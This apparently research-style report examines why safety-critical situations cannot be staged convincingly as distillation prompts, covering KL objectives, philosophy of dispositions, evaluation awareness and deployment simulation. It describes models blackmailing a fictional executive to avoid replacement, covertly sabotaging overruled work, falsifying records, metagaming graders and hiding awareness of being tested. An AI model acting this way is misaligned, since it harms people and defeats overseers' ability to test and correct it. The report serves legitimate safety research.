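# High-stakes situations that cannot be convincingly staged as distillation prompts

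## How one model is trained on another's answers, and what a prompt must do

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to save money, since a small student costs less to run than the large teacher it imitates. A developer whose current model behaves well may also train the next one on that model's answers to a large set of prompts, hoping that the new model will learn the good behaviour along with the skills.

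Suitable prompts are hard to write for the situations that matter most for safety. A developer cannot safely give a model a real chance to escape human oversight just to record what it does, and if the developer stages the chance, the model may recognise the test. Other situations require abilities that the teacher lacks, so no prompt can show what it would do in them. Where no suitable prompt exists, the student never trains on the situation, and its behaviour there depends on something other than direct imitation. How much that matters depends on how distillation uses prompts.

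### Three ways to copy a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, samples one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A student model can therefore copy either the teacher's text or the probabilities the teacher assigned at each step.

In sequence distillation, the developer collects text that the teacher wrote and trains the student to predict it. The developer needs only the text, as Song and Zheng explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The difference matters for rare behaviour. Suppose a teacher refuses a certain request 96 times in 100 and complies 4 times. A single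 transcript will most likely show only a refusal, but the teacher's probabilities at the token where the two responses diverge include the 4% chance of compliance.

Both methods train the student on text that it did not write. In use, it must continue its own text, and one early mistake can lead to a context that no training example covered. This concern predates language models. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that a learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's path can, in the worst case, accumulate a total loss that grows with ε times the square of the number of steps.

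On-policy distillation is a response to this. The student generates the text and the teacher's probabilities score each token, so the student gets feedback on the text it actually produces, including what follows its own mistakes. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the method on small students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, the students improved 2.1 times as much as under the older methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. On-policy distillation has since become a common part of the training that follows pretraining.

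A developer can use distillation to pass a well-behaved model's conduct to a successor with a different design. If the designs were the same, the developer could copy the weights, but weights work only in one particular arrangement of layers. The developer could also repeat the old model's safety training on the new one, but the same recipe may turn out differently in another network, and a year of watching the old model in use is evidence only about the old model. Distillation instead aims to reproduce the old model's finished behaviour directly. Sequence distillation can do this between very different designs because it uses text, the one thing they are sure to share, whereas logit matching in its standard form requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary of tokens.

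A large difference between the two models makes distillation harder, though. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 teacher–student pairs on mathematics problems. In 14 pairs, the student did better training on text it had written before distillation began than on fresh text it wrote throughout. The advantage was largest where the two models' most likely tokens overlapped least (a correlation of −0.73). Their explanation is that a student unlike its teacher drifts into text the teacher would never have produced, where the teacher's scores are a poor guide. Both models in each pair came from the same family, so a successor with a really new design may do worse than any of these students.

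### The objective, and what falls outside it

The methods have a common core. Let $D$ be the set of distillation prompts, $p_T(\cdot \mid x)$ the teacher's distribution over responses to a prompt $x$, and $p_S(\cdot \mid x)$ the student's. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this average small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

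KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each possible output is under the teacher than under the student, then averages these logarithms using the teacher's probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions match and large when the teacher often produces outputs that are unlikely under the student.

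In an invented example, an AI agent finds that the system logging its actions has failed, and it can either report the failure or continue without mentioning it. The teacher reports the failure with probability 0.99, and an untrained student does so with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64, and training reduces it towards zero by raising the student's probability of reporting.

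The order of the two distributions matters. With the student's distribution first, the same numbers give about 1.61, because the student puts half its probability on something the teacher almost never does. Researchers call the teacher-first version forward KL and the student-first version reverse KL. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, forward KL requires the student to cover everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL favours responses the teacher is likely to give. Sequence distillation approximately minimises forward KL, using samples of the teacher's text in place of its full distribution. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

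Now take a situation $x^*$ that is not in $D$. If $D$ holds $N$ equally weighted prompts, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

and $x^*$ appears nowhere in the sum. Imagine two students that give identical answers to all $N$ prompts, one of which would report the failed logging in $x^*$ while the other would exploit it. Their losses are equal to the last decimal place. Changing the student's probabilities at $x^*$ alone changes nothing in $L$, so the training signal cannot favour one student over the other. Including the situation only rarely helps only a little: a prompt that makes up a millionth of $D$ has a millionth of the weight.

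On-policy distillation does not close this gap, because the student always starts from a prompt in $D$, even though it may go on to write text that nobody foresaw. Agents are a partial exception. An agent's actions change its surroundings, so one starting prompt can lead to many later states, as Song and Zheng discuss at length. Even so, training reaches only the states that the training environment can produce, and a sealed sandbox with an imitation of the internet never produces a real internet connection.

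The same weights produce all of the student's answers, so training on $D$ also changes its behaviour outside $D$, and some dispositions transfer without matching prompts. The student's behaviour in $x^*$ therefore need not be random, but the algebra shows that the objective gives no assurance about it. It depends on how the student generalises from $D$.

People who evaluate distilled models often assume that a student that matches its teacher on the main metric has also kept the teacher's other relevant capabilities. Wang (2026), in the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this the retention assumption and argues that the inference is invalid. Distillation compares chosen signals (an answer, a set of probabilities, a chain of actions) on chosen inputs, so a student can lose a capability that the signals don't carry or the inputs never require. The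 paper collects examples from other people's research. In one, testing distilled code models with a method called MetaCompress revealed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that accuracy scores had missed. In the example most relevant to safety training, a student may keep the teacher's way of phrasing refusals but lose its sense of which requests to refuse.

Wang proposes picking the capabilities that matter, finding inputs that stress them, and measuring how far the student departs from the teacher on those inputs. This is practical for calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), because anyone can write ambiguous questions. It is much harder for conduct during a real opportunity to escape oversight, because the measurement requires running the teacher on the inputs that are missing. Wang allows for this in general terms, asking developers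 to measure what they can observe and acknowledge the rest.

The paper also includes the counterargument that some departures from the teacher are corrections. If the teacher would abuse a real opportunity, a student that doesn't inherit that tendency is an improvement.

### Dispositions, and tests that disturb them

The developer wants to pass on a disposition, which is what a model would do in a given situation, whether or not it is ever in that situation. For example, a model can be disposed to report a logging failure if it finds one, even if its logging never fails, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

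Testing for a disposition by creating the relevant situation can give the wrong answer, and philosophers have spent some thirty years collecting cases where it does. The cases are counterexamples to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis, which says that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. C. B. Martin's counterexample, published in 1994, is a dead electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire will find that it conducts, even though it was dead until the test. A reversed device would cut off a live wire at the moment of contact, so a test would wrongly show that the wire was dead.

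David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, described a finkish disposition as one that "would straight away vanish if put to the test". His example is a glass owned by a sorcerer who has decided to cast a protective spell on it the instant anything strikes it. Until then, the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, even though it would not break if struck.

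A mask instead leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A fragile glass in thick packing material survives a blow but is no less fragile. Alexander Bird's *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004) gives the case of a poison whose victim lives because he has taken an antidote, though the poison is chemically unchanged. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart when he hears the noise.

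Tests of language models can fail in each of these ways. Engineers who watch every action and stand ready to block it are a mask, so a harmless outcome says little about what the model would do unwatched. A scenario that supplies a motive and a grievance may give the model a tendency it did not have before, as the electro-fink makes the dead wire live. A model that acts out a villain because the prompt reads like a thriller is closer to the styrofoam dish than to the fragile glass.

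Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a harder case because the factor that interferes with the test is inside the model. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss objects that contain their own interfering factor. Their example is a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with rods that drop in and stop the reaction if radiation rises too far. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the single object made up of the uranium, the rods and the trigger mechanism is not. They conclude that an object containing its own fink or mask lacks the disposition altogether, though other philosophers, including Michael Fara, disagree.

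On Handfield and Bird's view, a test-aware model has a disposition to sabotage when an opportunity arises and nothing marks it as a test, rather than a plain disposition to sabotage that its awareness covers up. Fara's side might prefer to call it a masked disposition. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour inside and outside tests, which is what matters to a developer. A teacher's "true disposition" can therefore mean what the teacher would do if the situation arose and was real, rather than a hidden character beneath its behaviour.

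This condition is easier to state than to satisfy. Bird objects to rescuing the simple analysis by adding "and no antidote is present" to the circumstances, because nobody can list all the antidotes. A developer who tries to remove every sign that a scenario is staged has much the same problem, because there is no complete list of the cues a model might pick up.

Handfield and Bird use a puzzle from Saul Kripke that also applies to distillation. Two people have given the same answers to every addition problem so far, always with numbers below 57. One is adding, while the other is following a rule called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers don't show who is following which rule, though one would answer 125 to "68 plus 57" and the other 5. The teacher's answers to safe prompts are ambiguous in the same way.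 They fit "reports every failure of oversight" and "reports every failure of oversight except when the failure is real" equally well.

### The claim, and four conditions on a prompt

This report examines the claim that some critical situations cannot be turned into distillation prompts that show what the teacher would really do. A prompt would have to meet four conditions to show the teacher's real behavior. These conditions are only a frame for judging the seven cases that follow, and they do not come from a published source.

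1. The prompt is safe to run: nothing the teacher does in response can cause serious harm.
2. The teacher takes it for real: it responds as it would to the same situation outside a test.
3. The situation is within the teacher's abilities.
4. The disposition shows in what the student copies.

The first two conditions conflict. A developer makes a scenario safe by replacing whatever could do damage, using fake credentials, a simulated network or an imaginary colleague, and a model could notice any of these substitutions. The degree of conflict varies considerably. A request for dangerous advice can be genuine and still safe to run, since the developer only has to keep the answer in a file. A genuine chance for a model to copy its own weights to an outside server would not be safe. The second condition is also hard to verify, because it compares the teacher's response with one that nobody has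 observed.

The third condition covers situations that would arise only for a more capable system. A teacher that fails at a task can still be a useful guide to it. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained students on mathematics and programming problems, including ones the teacher had got wrong, and found that the teacher's scores on the students' own attempts were still useful for training. Weighting some attempts more than others improved results by up to 2.7 percentage points over a baseline that weighted them all equally. But those problems were only just beyond the teacher's ability, and each had a right answer to check the result against. Conduct in a situation that the teacher cannot bring about is further beyond its ability and has no such answer.

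The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a prompt can meet the others and still leave the student with nothing to copy. Suppose the teacher misbehaves once in a thousand runs of a realistic scenario. If the developer collects 100 responses, the chance that at least one contains the misbehaviour is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent, so the student will most likely train on responses that contain none. That may be welcome if the aim is a better student, but the developer will not have learnt about the teacher's misbehaviour. The same arithmetic applies to a rare and valuable habit, such as stopping to ask a human when a small detail looks wrong.

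The distillation method also affects whether the student learns a rare tendency. Logit distillation can pick one up from the teacher's probabilities, provided that the text reaches the point where the tendency would begin. On-policy distillation depends on what the student writes. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL penalises the student for responses the teacher finds improbable but puts little direct pressure on it to learn teacher behaviour it never tries. Song and Zheng describe the same weakness at the level of single tokens. When the teacher scores only the token the student picked, a low score pushes the student away from that token without indicating what the teacher would have preferred, and a token the student almost never picks gets little correction. In the logging example, a student that never starts to write a report might hardly learn to, even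 if the teacher strongly favours reporting.

Reverse KL also makes the student's output less varied in general. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that it lowered the output's entropy, a measure of variety, for every teacher in the comparison, while forward KL raised it. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, so it did not cause the drop. A developer who cares about the teacher's rarer responses therefore has a reason to prefer forward KL, whichever model writes the training text.

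A prompt that fails one of the four conditions cannot show the student what the teacher would do. The student will not necessarily behave badly when the situation arises, because the rest of its training may already have determined its behaviour, for better or worse. The claim about prompts therefore needs separate evidence from any claim about what the student inherits without them, and five of the seven cases bear on the prompts. The second condition is the one on which developers already have a good deal of data, since current models recognise many of the tests they are given.

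## Blackmail scenarios that models took for tests

The best-known staged crisis for an AI agent is a blackmail scenario that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. It is safe to run because the company, the emails and the victim are all fictional. Any current model could also carry it out, since the harmful act is a single email. But a teacher may not take the scenario for real. When Anthropic asked one of its models whether it thought the scenario was real, the rate of blackmail differed greatly between the runs where it said yes and those where it said no.

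### The scenario and the rates

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), each model plays Alex, an agent that reads all the email at a company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without human approval. Its assigned goal is to promote American interests. From the emails, Alex learns that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to wipe Alex that afternoon and install a replacement with different goals. It also learns that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair. Alex can try to save itself by threatening to expose him.

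The researchers wrote the emails so that nothing milder than blackmail seemed likely to work. Colleagues have already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board are temporarily unreachable, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agree with him. The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone.

Anthropic ran 16 models from several developers 100 times each, and 12 of them blackmailed Kyle in more than half of their runs. In another version, the prompt set no goal and the replacement model shared all of the current model's priorities, so the only threat was being replaced. Some models still blackmailed him about as often, while others almost never did.

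| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement with conflicting goals | Blackmail rate, replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

With neither a replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

These rates are specific to these prompts. The researchers had revised them repeatedly to bring out misconduct in two Claude models, and they acknowledge that the prompts place the incriminating facts close together, which may push a model to use them. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt. If so, the scenario partly created the tendency it was meant to test.

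### Asking the model whether it is real

In a further experiment, Anthropic added a notice to the prompt saying that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and told it to work out which before continuing. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 called the scenario a test 64.8 per cent of the time and real 21.4 per cent of the time, and gave no verdict in the remaining 13.8 per cent. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it called the scenario real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those where it called it a test.

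That is roughly 59 of 107 runs against 21 of 324, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the comparison is correlational, because the model produced the verdicts itself, in the same reasoning that led to its decision. Believing that Kyle was real may have led the model to blackmail him. Alternatively, the model may have become absorbed in the story early in some runs, which made it more likely both to accept the story as real and to blackmail Kyle. A model that already leans towards blackmail might also call the scenario real because that fits what it is about to do. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process behind its output, and draws no firm conclusion.

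The notice itself also reduced blackmail sharply. Opus 4's overall blackmail rate was 86 or 96 per cent without the notice, depending on the version, and between 16 and 30 per cent with it, whatever the model did in the runs without a verdict. Part of the drop may be due to the extra deliberation rather than the suggestion of a test. Anthropic suggests that models assume a scenario is real unless something prompts them to question it.

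### What a student would copy

Suppose that a developer uses such a scenario as a distillation prompt. The following model is an illustration and simplifies a good deal. In each run, the teacher takes the prompt for real with probability $q$ and otherwise takes it for a test. It blackmails at rate $r$ when it takes the prompt for real and at rate $t$ when it takes it for a test. Its overall rate is then

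$$b = q\,r + (1-q)\,t$$

Training moves the student's rate towards $b$. With $q = 0.1$ and Opus 4's figures for $r$ and $t$,

$$b = 0.1 \times 0.551 + 0.9 \times 0.065 \approx 0.114$$

The student trains towards about 11 per cent, although the teacher blackmails in 55 per cent of the runs it takes for real. The shortfall is

$$r - b = (1-q)(r-t)$$

which comes to about 44 percentage points here. It disappears if the teacher is certain that the prompt is real ($q = 1$) or if the teacher behaves the same way in both cases ($r = t$).

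The developer observes only $b$. A rate of 11 per cent could come from a teacher that never suspects a test and blackmails 11 per cent of the time, or from one that believes one run in ten is real and blackmails in all of those runs and in 1.5 per cent of the others. Collecting more samples measures $b$ more precisely but doesn't distinguish between these two teachers.

The lower figure might please a developer who wants a well-behaved student, but whether it would last depends on what else the student learned. If the training text includes the teacher's reasoning, in many examples the teacher will remark that the scenario looks like a test and then decide not to blackmail. The student may learn to refrain only when it sees signs of a test. In a real incident, such a student, if it had enough deployment awareness to tell the difference, would see no such signs and would blackmail at a rate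 nearer 55 per cent. A student that had learned only the overall frequency would stay near 11 per cent. The two students can have the same loss on the staged prompt.

For Opus 4, a $q$ of 0.1 is probably too low. Given the plain prompt, it blackmailed 96 per cent of the time, which is unlikely for a model that mostly suspected a test and held back for that reason. A student trained on those unfiltered answers would have moved towards that rate. So the prompt did reveal a bad disposition, or at least a willingness to play the part. The problem in the example arises when the teacher suspects a test without being told of one, and newer models are better at recognising tests.

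### Claude models that no longer blackmail

Opus 4 is now an old model. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation, with no blackmail.

One method Anthropic tried amounts to sequence distillation with the model as its own teacher. The researchers ran a model on scenarios very similar to those in the evaluation, kept only the responses in which it behaved well, and trained it on them. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the responses to include reasoning about the model's values reduced it to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well even though it looked nothing like the evaluation.

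Anthropic concludes that a model learns more from reasons than from actions alone. Under the credence model, filtering would have a further weakness, which Anthropic's experiment did not test for. If every transcript that contains blackmail is discarded from the example teacher's data, the good conduct that remains comes from situations the teacher took for real in 4.5 per cent of the original transcripts (0.1 × 0.449) and from situations it took for tests in 84 per cent (0.9 × 0.935). Filtering therefore removes the bad examples, but it also reduces the share of the data that shows how the teacher behaves when it thinks the stakes are real, from 10 per cent to about 5.

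A perfect score is as ambiguous as any other value of $b$. A model might take one run in ten for real, blackmail in 30 per cent of those, and never blackmail when it thinks it is being tested. Its overall rate would be 3 per cent, and it would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without blackmailing. A model can also score well on this kind of test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic temptations, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. The later models' better results outside the blackmail scenario are evidence that at least part of the improvement is real. Anthropic still does not consider its auditing good enough to rule out catastrophic autonomous action by Claude.

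Researchers can also get newer models to misbehave in other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated jobs, looking for failures. In one simulation, managers have overruled an agent's objection to a research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other eleven models, one did so once and the rest never did, although many intervened without permission and told the team. The researchers had refined the scenario using some of these models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against using the rates to rank the models.

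### How well models recognise tests

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Up to five questions were chosen for each model from a set of 20 wordings, four of them from an earlier benchmark, because a wording that drew good answers from one model could leave another close to guessing. Each transcript's score was the fraction of questions on which the model said the transcript was a test.

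The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. If that trend has continued, models released since then do better.

A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes a fair number of mistakes, and the credence $q$ for a particular prompt can't be worked out from that score. The score also depends on the mix of transcripts. Most of the evaluations were chats, many of them short exam-like questions, while a larger share of the real transcripts were long coding sessions. Telling these apart may be easier than recognising a carefully built story about an office as a test. Li and colleagues also found that how real a transcript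 looked depended on which model wrote it. In one of their comparisons, every model judged transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

The result of asking a model whether it is being tested is treated as an upper limit on how often it would notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it on its own. This assumes that the question does not create the suspicion and that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

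### Reasoning about the grader

A model can also consider more than whether a scenario is real or a test. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, applies the word to a model that reasons about grading or oversight outside the story it is in, such as whether there are hidden tests or whether anyone will check its logs.

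Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was in one rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming more broadly also increased on difficult engineering problems. In one test, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the change. They argue that thinking about how a grader works helps a model earn reward, so training on almost any graded task may encourage such thinking.

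Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

These findings complicate the credence formula. The models sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, or went back and forth between them within one piece of reasoning. A teacher may therefore have several guesses about its situation instead of one clear belief. If $c_h$ is the weight it gives to guess $h$, and $b_h$ is its rate of misconduct under that guess, the formula becomes

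$$b = \sum_h c_h\, b_h$$

The teacher might guess that the situation is real, that a grader rewards honesty, or that a grader rewards finishing the task at any cost. The student trains towards an average over these guesses.

### Why a silent model may still be aware

Developers often measure whether a model recognises tests by searching its reasoning for remarks that it may be in one. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The rate of spontaneous remarks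 fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so counting only the remarks would have suggested that awareness was declining.

OpenAI faced a similar question in a test where o3 could falsify records. Metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent at the end of the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

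Several groups have therefore looked for awareness in a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers take pairs of prompts, such as one that introduces a real user and one that introduces an AI evaluator, and average the difference between the activations they produce. This gives a direction along which they can score other prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built such probes for six models whose weights anyone can download. At its best layer, each probe separated ordinary user chats from the prompts of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness.

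User chats and honesty tests differ in style and subject as well as purpose, and a probe may pick up any of those differences. The probes also did little to predict which responses would mention a test, and for most of the models they did no better than a random direction. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that the models knew they were being tested and did not say so.

To test such tools against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to keep all mention of the evaluation out of its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other families of methods on the model's activations, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign was an imperfect record of awareness, since it mostly appeared after exam-like questions. On a set of agentic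 misalignment scenarios it appeared in at most 0.4 per cent of runs, whereas the original model, before this training, had stated a suspicion that it was being evaluated in 13.5 per cent.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports evidence from the blackmail scenario itself, using a different tool, which translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In runs where Claude declined to blackmail and voiced no suspicion, the tool produced sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These translations can be wrong, but they give a reason to doubt that a transcript with no mention of testing shows what Claude would do if the situation were real.

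### Suppressing the suspicion, and adding it

To test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to edit the model's written reasoning. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes such experiments on o3, which Apollo carried out with OpenAI. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about evaluation from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts into reasoning that had none. Neither edit completely determined how the model behaved. Hobbhahn suggests that the model weighs several goals at once, or that some of the awareness remains after the visible words are deleted.

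Other experiments change the activations directly. Hobbhahn describes one from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Anthropic has since tried this on the blackmail scenario, using what it calls the J-space, a part of the model's activity whose contents the model could put into words. The researchers collected words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" and suppressed the matching concepts. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Mowshowitz writes that the suppression can lead to misconduct, and he assumes that some "automatic" awareness survives it.

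These interventions are better evidence than Opus 4's verdicts because the researchers chose which runs to change, but they don't perfectly isolate awareness of tests. Anthropic's *Global workspace* notes that the concept "fake" also appears in the J-space when Claude reads search results that secretly try to manipulate it. Suppressing "fake" may therefore also make a model less wary of real tricks, which could explain some of the extra misconduct.

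For distillation, suppression could raise $q$ without a more convincing story. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists it among possible remedies, along with making tests resemble deployment and limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. More convincing stories can be hard to write. Hobbhahn recalls that his team had to change the whole setup of a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model would not believe in an o4 or an o5 because it was sure that the next model had to be GPT-5.

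In principle, a developer could suppress the teacher's suspicion that it is being tested while it answers the distillation prompts, then train the student on the answers. But those answers would come from an altered network, and the developer would have to assume that the alteration had removed only the suspicion. If the altered teacher behaved worse, the developer would learn something important about the teacher but have fewer answers worth training the student on.

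### Awareness that changes nothing, or makes conduct worse

This matters less if suspicion has little effect on conduct. In the formula, the shortfall is zero whenever $r = t$, however sure the teacher is that it is in a test. There is some evidence that the effect is small. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who manipulated awareness of being tested inside several models and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction.

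Gemini 3.1 Pro's interference with the simulated research project shows a similar pattern. The model wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of the 20 runs and interfered secretly in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues note that the difference means little with so few runs. The comparison also counts only stated suspicion, so the model may have suspected a test in some of the other eight runs too. Still, the results show that a model can state that it may be in a test and misbehave anyway.

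The results may conflict partly because researchers have counted different thoughts as evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning treated the test as one of ability. To check whether this interpretation affected compliance, the researchers started the model's reasoning with prepared snippets, and 10 of the 11 shifted compliance in the predicted direction. Two teachers can therefore both recognise a scenario as a test, but one may refuse while the other complies.

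A teacher that suspects it is being tested can look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model may also misjudge what an alignment test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises such a test but concludes that the right answer is always to follow instructions, including dangerous ones.

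As an invented example, suppose a teacher misbehaves in 2 per cent of the cases it takes for real and 30 per cent of those it takes for a game. If it takes a tenth of cases for real ($q = 0.1$), its overall rate is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.30, or about 27 per cent. Training a student on those answers without filtering them would teach it misconduct that the teacher would rarely commit in a real incident.

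## Replaying real conversations and recorded incidents

A developer that struggles to write a convincing scenario can take one from real use. Its deployed models have had millions of conversations, mostly with people who wanted something done. If the developer truncates one of these conversations and has a model write the next turn, nearly everything the model reads is genuine, so there are few signs of a test.

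Attempts to make invented scenarios more convincing have had limited success. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which one model improvises a scenario for another. The improvising model drafted several versions of each move and revised them on advice from a copy of the model under test. Another copy then compared the finished audit with a real conversation and chose the more realistic one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10 per cent of the time without the revisions and 26 per cent with them, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2 to 7 per cent.

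The revisions also tended to make audits stray from the situations they were meant to test. GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The more realistic audits never combined all three. Realism also improved in audits that followed their instructions, so this drift explains only part of the gain.

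### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI calls its version of the real-use approach deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. It works as follows:

1. Take recent conversations with a model already in use, strip out identifying information, and pick user messages at random.
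2. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and measure the known kinds with a fixed grading prompt for each.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates with the forecast.

The data consisted of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the measurements from real use.

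OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test prompts, which come from conversations that had previously led a model to misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the test prompts 7 times.

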